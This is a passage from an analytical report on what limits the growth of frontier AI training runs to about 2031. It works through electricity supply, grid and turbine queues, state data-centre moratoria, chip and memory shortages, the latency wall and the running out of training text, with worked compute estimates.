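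Progress of this kind therefore ends only when spending stops growing fast enough to sustain it. Nesov estimates that a frontier training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and puts the figure for 2026 at $22–35 billion. On that trend, one would cost about $150 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $900 billion in 2030. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as hardware gets cheaper, and he expects pretraining to scale up about three times more slowly from some point in 2027–2029. Compute would still be growing, and a government that wanted a particular capability for military reasons could keep paying after private investors had given up.

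## Electricity as a limit on the largest training runs

A developer with the money for a very large training run still has to find electricity for the chips. Power plants in the United States produced an average of 477 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) in 2023, so a run that draws 10 GW would take about 2% of the country's output. The hard part is getting that much power to one site, or to a few linked sites, within a few years. Epoch AI judged in its 2024 study of the limits on scaling to 2030 that power would probably run short first, ahead of chip manufacturing.

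### From power to training compute

The size of a training run follows from the power supply, the efficiency of the chips, the share of their peak speed that the run achieves (utilisation) and the length of the run:

compute = power × FLOP per joule × utilisation × time

Take a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It draws about 140 kilowatts, and each chip performs up to 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A supply of 10 GW is enough for about 71,000 racks, or 5.1 million chips, with a combined peak of 1.29×10²² FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the run achieves 40% of that peak. Over three and a half months, or 9.2 million seconds, the total is

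1.29×10²² × 0.4 × 9.2×10⁶ ≈ 4.7×10²⁸ FLOP.

Before counting cooling and other overheads, 10 GW supports a training run of roughly 5×10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of Grok 4. If those overheads add 20% to the power demand, the same 10 GW supports about 3.9×10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI's figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is four times higher, although it assumes only about 6 GW. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips needed 27 megawatts (MW), and scales the compute up 5,000-fold. Epoch AI then expects chips to become four times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double the work per joule, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the extra power by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times Llama's power. The same assumptions close the gap with the worked example:

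| Step | Factor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 10 GW, 16-bit numbers, 3.5 months | – | 4.7×10²⁸ |
| Reduce the power to 6 GW | ×0.6 | 2.8×10²⁸ |
| Use 8-bit numbers | ×2 | 5.7×10²⁸ |
| Run for 7 months | ×2 | 1.1×10²⁹ |
| Use more efficient chips | ×1.8 | 2.1×10²⁹ |

The last factor is only 1.8 because Blackwell racks already do about twice as much computation per joule as the chips that trained Llama. At recent rates of improvement, chip designers would need two or three years to achieve the remaining gain.

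The weakest assumption is that training runs will lengthen to seven months. A developer that spends seven months on one run can't use the better methods that researchers find during it, and a rival that starts later may overtake it. If runs stay at three and a half months, 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs roughly 12 GW even with the better chips.

### Forecasts for 2030

Three pieces of work from Epoch AI give estimates for the largest run, and they answer somewhat different questions.

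| Estimate | Power | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, one site | 1–5 GW | Companies build the biggest campuses they were then discussing |
| 2024 study, linked US sites | 2–45 GW | Data-centre power grows 10–30% a year, and one company gets a large share |
| Forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | 4–16 GW | Demand from training grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year |
| *AI in 2030* | about 10 GW | The past growth of 2.1-fold a year continues |

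The first two rows estimate supply. Epoch AI converts the single-site range into 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP, and the linked-site range into 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP. In its central case for linked sites, US data-centre capacity grows from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company gets a third of that 30 GW and devotes 80% of its share to one run, which therefore draws about 8 GW. The top of the linked-site range, 45 GW, exceeds the 30 GW that the central case leaves for all AI in the country.

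The last two rows estimate demand. In the forecast with EPRI, Epoch AI assumes that training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year while the leading chips become 40% more efficient each year. It also expects runs to lengthen more slowly than before, which increases the power they need. The forecast does not model in detail whether anyone can supply that power. According to the forecast, more than 50 GW of AI capacity in the United States is plausible by 2030, and the earlier study's share for one company would be about 13 GW of that. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI acknowledges that runs above a few gigawatts may prove impossible to organise by then.

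A run of about 10 GW by 2030 therefore looks possible if construction goes well, but probably not at a single site. For comparison, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had received six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Those six have a capacity of 618 MW, according to an Epoch AI conversion cited in Kern's *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (2026).

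### Queues for the grid and for turbines

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI put the price of a gas power plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt in 2024, while the Nvidia H100 chips that a kilowatt could run cost about $17,000. A developer can therefore afford several times the normal price for power. Paying more helps it get ahead of other buyers, but manufacturers and grid operators still need time to add capacity.

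A large new data centre normally has to wait for the grid operator to study its request and for engineers to build the lines and substations it needs. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses waits of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. These figures come from power plants that applied to join the grid, so they are only a rough guide to data centre waits. Delays in connecting power plants also matter, because those plants would supply the new sites. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) reports that over 2,300 GW of generation and storage is waiting to connect, and that the median project takes about five years from request to operation, up from under two a decade ago. A new long-distance transmission line typically takes about ten years.

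Companies that build their own gas plants face a separate wait for turbines. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had 116 GW of gas turbines on order or reserved in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. The total reached 122 GW in the third quarter, when the company sold delivery slots for 2032, according to the stock-market article *GE Vernova Aktie* (2026). Data centres accounted for only about a fifth of the contracted capacity at mid-year, so they are competing with utilities and factories for turbines.

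Some of this backlog may never turn into power plants. GE Vernova's chief executive expects at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, but only about 90 GW of that would be firm orders, and the rest would be reserved slots. Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* also describes a contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank covering just under 8 GW for a power plant and data centre at one site in Ohio, well above the top of Epoch AI's single-site range. GE Vernova expects deliveries to speed up in 2028 and 2029, but SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November after revising its supply plans for several data-centre projects, including this one.

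### The Texas pause and the moratoria

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to join the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He paused approvals of new connections until the audit was complete. By then the grid operator, ERCOT, had an estimated 474 GW of connection requests. The order led ERCOT to delay its first batch review of large projects (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

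The 474 GW is more than five times the record demand on the Texas grid. Developers often file duplicate requests or apply before they have a customer, and Kern quotes the state's chief utility regulator saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." An audit that removes speculative projects could help serious ones connect sooner.

In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which on-site gas plants also need. The state's environmental agency resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Resuming reviews did not in itself reopen grid connections. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, ERCOT plans to report its findings on 10 December, and regulators are to discuss them a week later. By then Abbott will have only a few weeks left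 in office. He lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own pause from January until the legislature passes new rules.

A long pause in Texas would matter nationally. One analyst quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* expects the state to provide 25–30% of the data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and another estimates that Hinojosa's win could delay 13 GW. That is more than the 10 GW needed for the run in the worked example, although several companies would have shared the 13 GW.

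Opposition to data centres has also spread well beyond Texas, over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, 46 of them in favour of tighter control, according to a count cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Of the 34 governors whose elections had been called, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) classed 35% as supporters of bans or moratoria.

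The details vary by state:

- New York already has a moratorium. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reports that a bill with stringent further rules is on its way to the governor.
- Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised to pause new construction by executive order.
- New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised the same for large projects on her first day. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) describes a proposed state moratorium that might last 18 months.

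Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, wants a national data center moratorium before his party loses its majority, and that some House Democrats support a similar bill.

Most of these measures are temporary and apply to new projects. Large sites take at least two years to build, so a pause in 2027 would probably reduce the power available from about 2029 and have little effect on training runs before then. A pause in a few states would push projects into other states. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, though Congress could end it faster than companies can build a power plant.

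### Ways round, and the time each takes

| Way round | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and batteries on site | about 2 years | Land, and long cloudy spells |
| Gas plant on site | 3–4 years, or more for late orders | Turbines and air permits |
| Several linked sites | No new plant if the sites have spare power | Fast links, and energy lost to waiting |
| More efficient chips | 2–3 years to halve the power per FLOP | Supply of new chips |
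| Building abroad | Depends on the country | Local grids, and the same turbine queue |

Newkirk and colleagues compared the on-site options with a grid connection by counting the computing that a developer loses while waiting for the grid. Their standard site has 100,000 chips and needs about 131 MW. At the market rent of $2.40 per chip per hour, a year's delay costs the owner about $2.1 billion. Off-grid solar in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas industrial users in the east of the state pay less than 6 cents for grid power. The chips use roughly 800 million kilowatt-hours a year, so solar would cost about $170 million a year more than grid power. A one-year delay therefore costs about as much as the extra expense of solar over 12 years.

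On this basis, solar with batteries is the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or in about 55% if gas plants take three years instead of four. But at the median location, the grid becomes the better choice once a chip-hour is worth less than $1.61, which could happen if investment in AI collapsed and rents fell.

The two-year timeline is also less certain for very large sites. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a steady 10 GW needs at least 40 GW of panels. Newkirk and colleagues assume 4.17 acres per megawatt, so those panels would need about 680 square kilometres of land, not counting any extra panels to cover cloudy weeks.

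Gas needs far less land, but the estimate of three to four years assumes that turbines arrive within about three years. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new orders, so the estimate mainly applies to companies that already have a place in the queue. Chevron plans to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from a gas plant in West Texas that is expected to deliver power in 2028. The freeze on grid connections did not stop the project because the plant has no grid connection, but Chevron had yet to make its final investment decision. Kern notes that several other off-grid projects in Texas have no customers.

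Developers can link several sites so that they don't have to find all the power in one place. Each site holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of text to calculate changes to the parameters. The sites then exchange and average these changes, and start the next batch from the same updated model. Google has trained models across several campuses, and Microsoft has connected data centres in different states for the same purpose.

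Distance slows this process less than one might expect. Epoch AI considers a fibre loop of 11,000 km around the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could fit in about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of about 6×10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the 2×10²⁹ in question.

The amount of data in each update is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single network switch from 2024 would take about five seconds to pass on each update, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can install many switches and fibres in parallel, and the links Epoch AI expects by 2030 would raise the limit to between 3×10²⁹ and 2×10³¹ FLOP. These links would cost little compared with the chips.

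Linked sites waste some energy. Mehboob and Zink note that chips draw 25–35% of their peak power while they wait for the slowest site, and that beyond some number of sites, adding more makes training less energy-efficient. They propose grouping nearby sites and exchanging updates between groups less often. In a simulation with 100 sites, this cut energy use by a factor of up to 3.9, with about the same training time or slightly less. The result is encouraging, but a frontier run might not achieve the same saving because it would probably use far fewer and much larger sites.

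More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given run. Epoch AI reports that the efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year. At that rate, a run that needs 10 GW today would need about 5 GW in two years. Developers get this benefit only as they replace old chips, so the reduction depends on how many new chips factories can make.

Building abroad could avoid American moratoria. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites plans for 5 GW at the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, but notes that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4% of the world's new data-centre capacity. A gas-powered campus abroad would still need turbines from the same few manufacturers.

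### What a power limit would do to progress

A power shortage would probably stop the growth of training runs at a level well above today's. The low end of Epoch AI's range for a single-site training run, 10²⁸ FLOP, is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A moderate shortage would also cause only a short delay. When training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer that gets 5 GW instead of 10 GW falls about six months behind the trend.

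Slower growth over several years matters more. The next table assumes that chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, algorithms still improve threefold a year, and training runs stay the same length.

| Yearly growth in power for the largest run | Training compute, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2.2 (recent trend) | ×3.1 | ×9.2 | 3.1 |
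| ×1.3 | ×1.8 | ×5.5 | 4.1 |
| No growth | ×1.4 | ×4.2 | 4.8 |

Even if power did not grow at all, a dangerous ability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would be delayed by less than two years. If scarce compute also slowed algorithmic progress to twofold a year, the time in the last row would rise to 6.7 years.

There is no reason to expect an electricity shortage to hold back dangerous abilities more than harmless ones. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power, so a company could keep enlarging its most important training run for a while by diverting power from the other two uses. The shortage would favour companies that already have grid connections and turbine slots, and countries that can build power plants quickly. If it mainly held back the leading American developers, their rivals might catch up.

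The shortage would probably last for several years and ease gradually. Turbines ordered now will arrive in the early 2030s, while solar sites could open sooner. Each new plant adds a small part of the power the largest runs need, so developers and governments would have time to see larger runs coming. The main exception is if companies keep buying chips they cannot yet power, because a new power connection could then switch on many of them at once.

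## Chips, memory and factories as a limit on compute

In 2024 Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips did, but by early 2026 some of the biggest buyers reported the opposite. C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors that he had asked cloud companies about their plans for so many data centres. They answered that they had started working on power five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also concludes that chips are the limit, and that the largest cloud companies would spend even more if factories could make enough advanced ones.

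Some buyers are in a different position. Broadcom supplies AI chips to several developers, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that it could ship "significantly more" of them. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, reports that Tan kept his forecast down partly because he doubted that customers would have sites ready in time.

### From wafer to rack

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package, and the pieces come from different factories.

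1. A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.
2. Memory makers produce dies of DRAM, the working memory found in every phone and laptop, and stack them to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The stacks feed data to the logic dies much faster than ordinary DRAM could. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
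3. In advanced packaging, a specialist plant mounts the logic dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a shared base that connects them. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, is the most widely used.
4. Other companies fix the packages to circuit boards and build the boards into servers and racks.

A chip needs all of its parts to work, so the scarcest part limits how many chips the industry can build. If it has enough logic dies for ten million chips but enough memory for only eight million, it can build eight million.

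### Which step runs short

Until recently the scarce steps were packaging and HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Packaging has since become easier to get. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites an industry forecast that the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But the gap hasn't closed. According to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*, Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand another company's packaging lines.

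Memory is now probably the tightest constraint on compute. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, told investors in October that it expected the shortage to continue through 2030. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* goes further and describes SK Hynix's DRAM and HBM as sold out through 2029.

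Memory suppliers benefit when customers fear a shortage, and the head of the computer maker Acer has accused suppliers of exaggerating this one. He expects prices of mainstream PC parts to turn in late 2027, while a memory-module maker does not expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* (2026). Buyers' behavior is better evidence than either forecast. Some now sign contracts of up to five years and pay 25–30% in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory deals.

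Memory makers are slow to expand supply because they are short of wafers. Each extra bit of HBM uses wafer capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary DRAM. In March the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group put the wafer shortfall at over 20% and said adding wafers takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026)). In one forecast, total DRAM capacity grows by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year.

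The supply of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers is a close second among the limits on compute. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites an estimate that TSMC will be unable to build enough capacity for at least two more years. TSMC is converting older equipment and building new fabs. A fab in Arizona should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, and others in Tainan and Japan should follow in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

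### The lead-time argument

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of compute even if investors had plenty of money. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to fund a smaller increase first, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. But larger increases take longer to build, so investors wait longer for each round of results.

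| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

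From the top of the table to the bottom, investment increases about ten-thousandfold and the lead time increases by four to five years. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

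The post does not explain how one extra year per tenfold becomes a five-year delay. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so simply adding a year for each would move the date only to about 2032. The 2035 date does come out if the waits accumulate. Suppose the developer always grows in 2.2-fold steps, and each step takes a year plus all the lead time that earlier steps have added. One step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it adds about a third of a year to every step that follows. The 5.3 steps to a trillion dollars then take

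1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 + (0.33 × 2.71) ≈ 9.3 years,

which leads from mid-2025 to late 2034. This may not be the authors' own method, but it shows how much the date depends on an assumption that investors never respond to longer waits by taking bigger steps or by starting one step before the last has paid off. The post is also inconsistent about the delay itself, since near the end it gives eight months per tenfold as the main estimate and four as a plausible alternative. In the same calculation, eight months would give 2033 and four months 2032.

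Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. Investors might not need to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks could predict what a model will earn. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when such projects typically take one to two years. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. They still expect a slowdown, although perhaps a smaller one. Colossus is weaker evidence than it seems, because xAI put up a building quickly and filled it with chips that existing fabs could make, and no leading-edge fab has been built comparably fast.

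A year later, the slowdown has yet to appear in spending. If the waits accumulate as in the calculation above, a developer's compute should by now be growing about 1.8-fold a year. But Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year, and NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue 110% higher than a year before. Higher memory prices account for some of that growth, so compute has grown less than spending. The calculation also puts most of the delay after 2028, so it is too early to test it properly.

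The prepayments and five-year contracts are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they show companies paying for several steps ahead without waiting for results. The construction times in the table seem more reliable. SK Group's figure of four to five years for new memory wafers matches the last row. The industry has reached that construction time before any single developer has spent $300 billion, because many companies are buying at once.

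### Taking chips from other uses

One developer's compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in its 2024 study that a single company might own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips and could use about 80% of its own for training, so one run could use 8–32% of the world total. The largest runs' share would reach that ceiling in two to four years if it started at 2.5% and doubled roughly every year.

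A developer can also move chips it already has from experiments and customers to its main training run. Edelman and Ho expected this to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if total compute grew more slowly. With total compute growing 2.2-fold a year, training's share has to rise about 2.3-fold each year to keep that pace. A developer that starts with a third of its chips on training would have 76% of them there after one year, and couldn't keep the pace for a second year because that would take 172% of its chips. Moving chips also reduces revenue from customers and leaves researchers with less compute for finding better algorithms.

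The industry as a whole is also shifting wafers to AI. AI chips take up just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, and The Decoder cites a projection of 86% for 2027, with most of the added share taken from smartphones. Moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI would be enough for about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The rise from 60% to 86% would increase the supply for AI by over 40% without any new fabs. Taking every remaining wafer after that would add only another 16%, and further growth would have to come from new fabs or better chips.

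### The latency wall

A developer with unlimited chips would eventually run into a different limit, because parts of a training run have to happen in order. A model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Each batch of text has to go through all the layers and back again before the next batch can start. More chips can share the arithmetic within a layer, but they then have to exchange results, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second. (The slower exchange between distant sites happens only once per batch.) Epoch AI calls the resulting limit on training compute the latency wall:

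length of run ≥ number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

In its optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens and a nine-month run. Under these assumptions, the largest possible model has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trains on 1.4×10¹⁶ tokens, or about 230 million batches. Nine months leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, which is enough for about 850 layers. The full run takes about 6×10³¹ FLOP.

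In a very large cluster, chips must also communicate between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7×10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's overall range for the limit is 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Even the low end is 15 times the 2×10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030, and about 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At the current growth rate, training runs would not reach the low end until the early 2030s.

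Engineers can raise this limit on the size of training runs by connecting more chips directly, designing models with fewer layers, or processing more text in each batch. Bigger batches help only up to a point, beyond which the extra text improves the model very little. That point may rise as models grow. If it rises with the cube root of model size, as one conjecture holds, the limit increases about tenfold. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about layers and text, using faster links to halve the delay allows a run almost three times as large. The estimate of the limit uses 2024 hardware, so the limit is better treated as a distant constraint than as a fixed number.

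### Slower growth, in fewer hands

A chip shortage would still allow much larger models than today's. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run chip supply would allow in 2030 is 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP. The lower half of that range now seems more likely, because Epoch did not expect a shortage of logic wafers. Even 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Compute would still keep growing. The study projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100% annually, and that each new chip would be 44% faster than one from the year before. At the low end of that range, the combined computing power of the chips made each year would still grow about 1.9-fold annually. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, and a dangerous ability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute arrives in four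 years instead of three. If the number of chips made grew only as fast as DRAM capacity, at 22% a year, the ability would arrive about two months later still.

The shortage would hurt some developers much more than others, but it would make little difference to which AI skills improve. Companies that already own chips can keep using them, and those that can prepay for years of supply get most of the new ones. A smaller buyer may have to pay 30–50% above contract prices for memory on the open market. Frontier training would therefore stay with a handful of rich companies. That would make it easier for governments to track dangerous systems, but would leave fewer outsiders with enough compute to check those companies' claims.

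The shortage would probably ease between 2028 and the early 2030s as new fabs open. The fabs open one at a time and take months to reach full output, so a developer with empty, powered data centers can fill them only as fast as the fabs deliver chips. If demand fell just as the fabs opened, memory would go from shortage to glut, as it often has before.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would be far more abrupt. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, counts 13 new TSMC fabs due to open in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere. Losing Taiwan's fabs would cut the supply of new chips for years, though the chips already in data centres would keep working.

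## Running out of text to train on

A developer with enough chips and electricity can still run short of text. New factories and power plants add to the supply of compute every year, but the stock of public writing grows slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found that the training sets of language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and estimated that text on the web grows by no more than 10% a year.

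### How much text a training run needs

Hoffmann's recipe works out at about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Combined with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule for compute, it gives the text needed for a run of any size:

tokens = √(compute × tokens per parameter ÷ 6)

Many recent models need far more than 20 tokens per parameter because they are sparse. Their designers split much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts to process each token. Only the parameters used to process a token, called active parameters, require compute. A sparse model can therefore be much larger for the same compute, but it needs more text for each active parameter.

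Nesov used experiments from January 2025 to estimate how much more data sparse models need. A model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. One that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as many. Meta's tests for Llama 3.1 put the best ratio for a dense model at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the ratios for the two sparse models are about 120 and 240.

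| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4×10²⁷ FLOP | Text for 5×10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Hoffmann) | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 40 (dense, Llama 3.1) | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 120 (an eighth active) | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 (a thirty-second active) | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

In 2025 Nesov compared the bottom row with the largest training sets developers had disclosed, 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A run of 4×10²⁷ FLOP, which he thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. Training on 40 trillion tokens five times would supply only half of that. For the larger run, which he placed in 2028 or 2029, a developer would have to find 100 trillion tokens and repeat them 14 times, and he doubted this would work well.

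### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so the total is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, has about 130 trillion.

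Much of the web's text is spam, boilerplate or gibberish. From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10–40% of it is worth training on once duplicates are removed. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Will we run out of data?*, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Bengio and colleagues cite about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality public text, which shows how much the estimate depends on the quality standard.

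Villalobos and colleagues expected that, if past trends continued, one training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. They assumed 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP, but at 240 tokens per parameter they are enough for only 2.3×10²⁷, less than five times the compute of Grok 4. A developer who is short of text can use a less sparse model, which needs less text but is somewhat less efficient. Nesov estimates that a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time performs as well as a dense one trained with six times the compute, provided it has all the text it needs.

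### The shortfall to 2031

In 2026 Nesov revised his figures. He now assumes that a leading developer has 200 trillion tokens of distinct data, perhaps half of it text, and that hardware limits keep models at the lower sparsity until 2028. He also assumes three-month training runs at 40% utilisation, with power growing from 300 MW for the 2026 model to 11 GW for the 2031 model.

| Model of | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Multiple of the 200 trillion available | Passes through the data |
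|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2027 | 6×10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2×10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 | 3.9 |

The last column follows his rule that a developer short of text splits the gap evenly between repeating the data and enlarging the model. In 2028, for example, the gap is 4.5-fold, so the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters as it would with plentiful text, and trains on all the available text 2.1 times.

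The 200 trillion figure is a guess, because the leading developers do not publish what they have collected, but it fits reasonably well with the Villalobos study. That study's 300 trillion tokens already include repeats. Dividing by three to five to remove them leaves 60–100 trillion tokens of distinct text, compared with Nesov's roughly 100 trillion.

A large shortfall in text causes a much smaller loss of progress. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would have about 30 times the effective pretraining compute of the 2026 model with enough data, and guesses 20 times with the shortfall. If growth is steady over the two years, that puts the developer about three months behind. The shortfall matters more after 2028. He expects the step from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the step from 2026 to 2028. That is roughly a sevenfold increase in effective compute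 from 11 times the physical compute.

### Reading the same text again

Most of these projections depend on how well repetition works. The standard result comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who trained models on the same text for many passes, or epochs. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their findings, up to about four passes did almost no harm compared with fresh text, further passes brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at 40. Their formula replaces the amount of text with an effective amount:

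effective text = distinct text × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))]

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. Villalobos and colleagues report that repetition can multiply a dataset by at most 15, which corresponds to an R* of 14. At that value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10 times, and 40 passes 14 times.

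In this formula an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it can do harm. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. After enough repetition the models overfitted, meaning that they memorised their training text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models overfitted sooner, and each further pass did more damage than the one before. The simplest version of their formula treats repeats as fresh text and then adds a penalty to the loss:

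penalty = P × R × parameters ÷ distinct tokens

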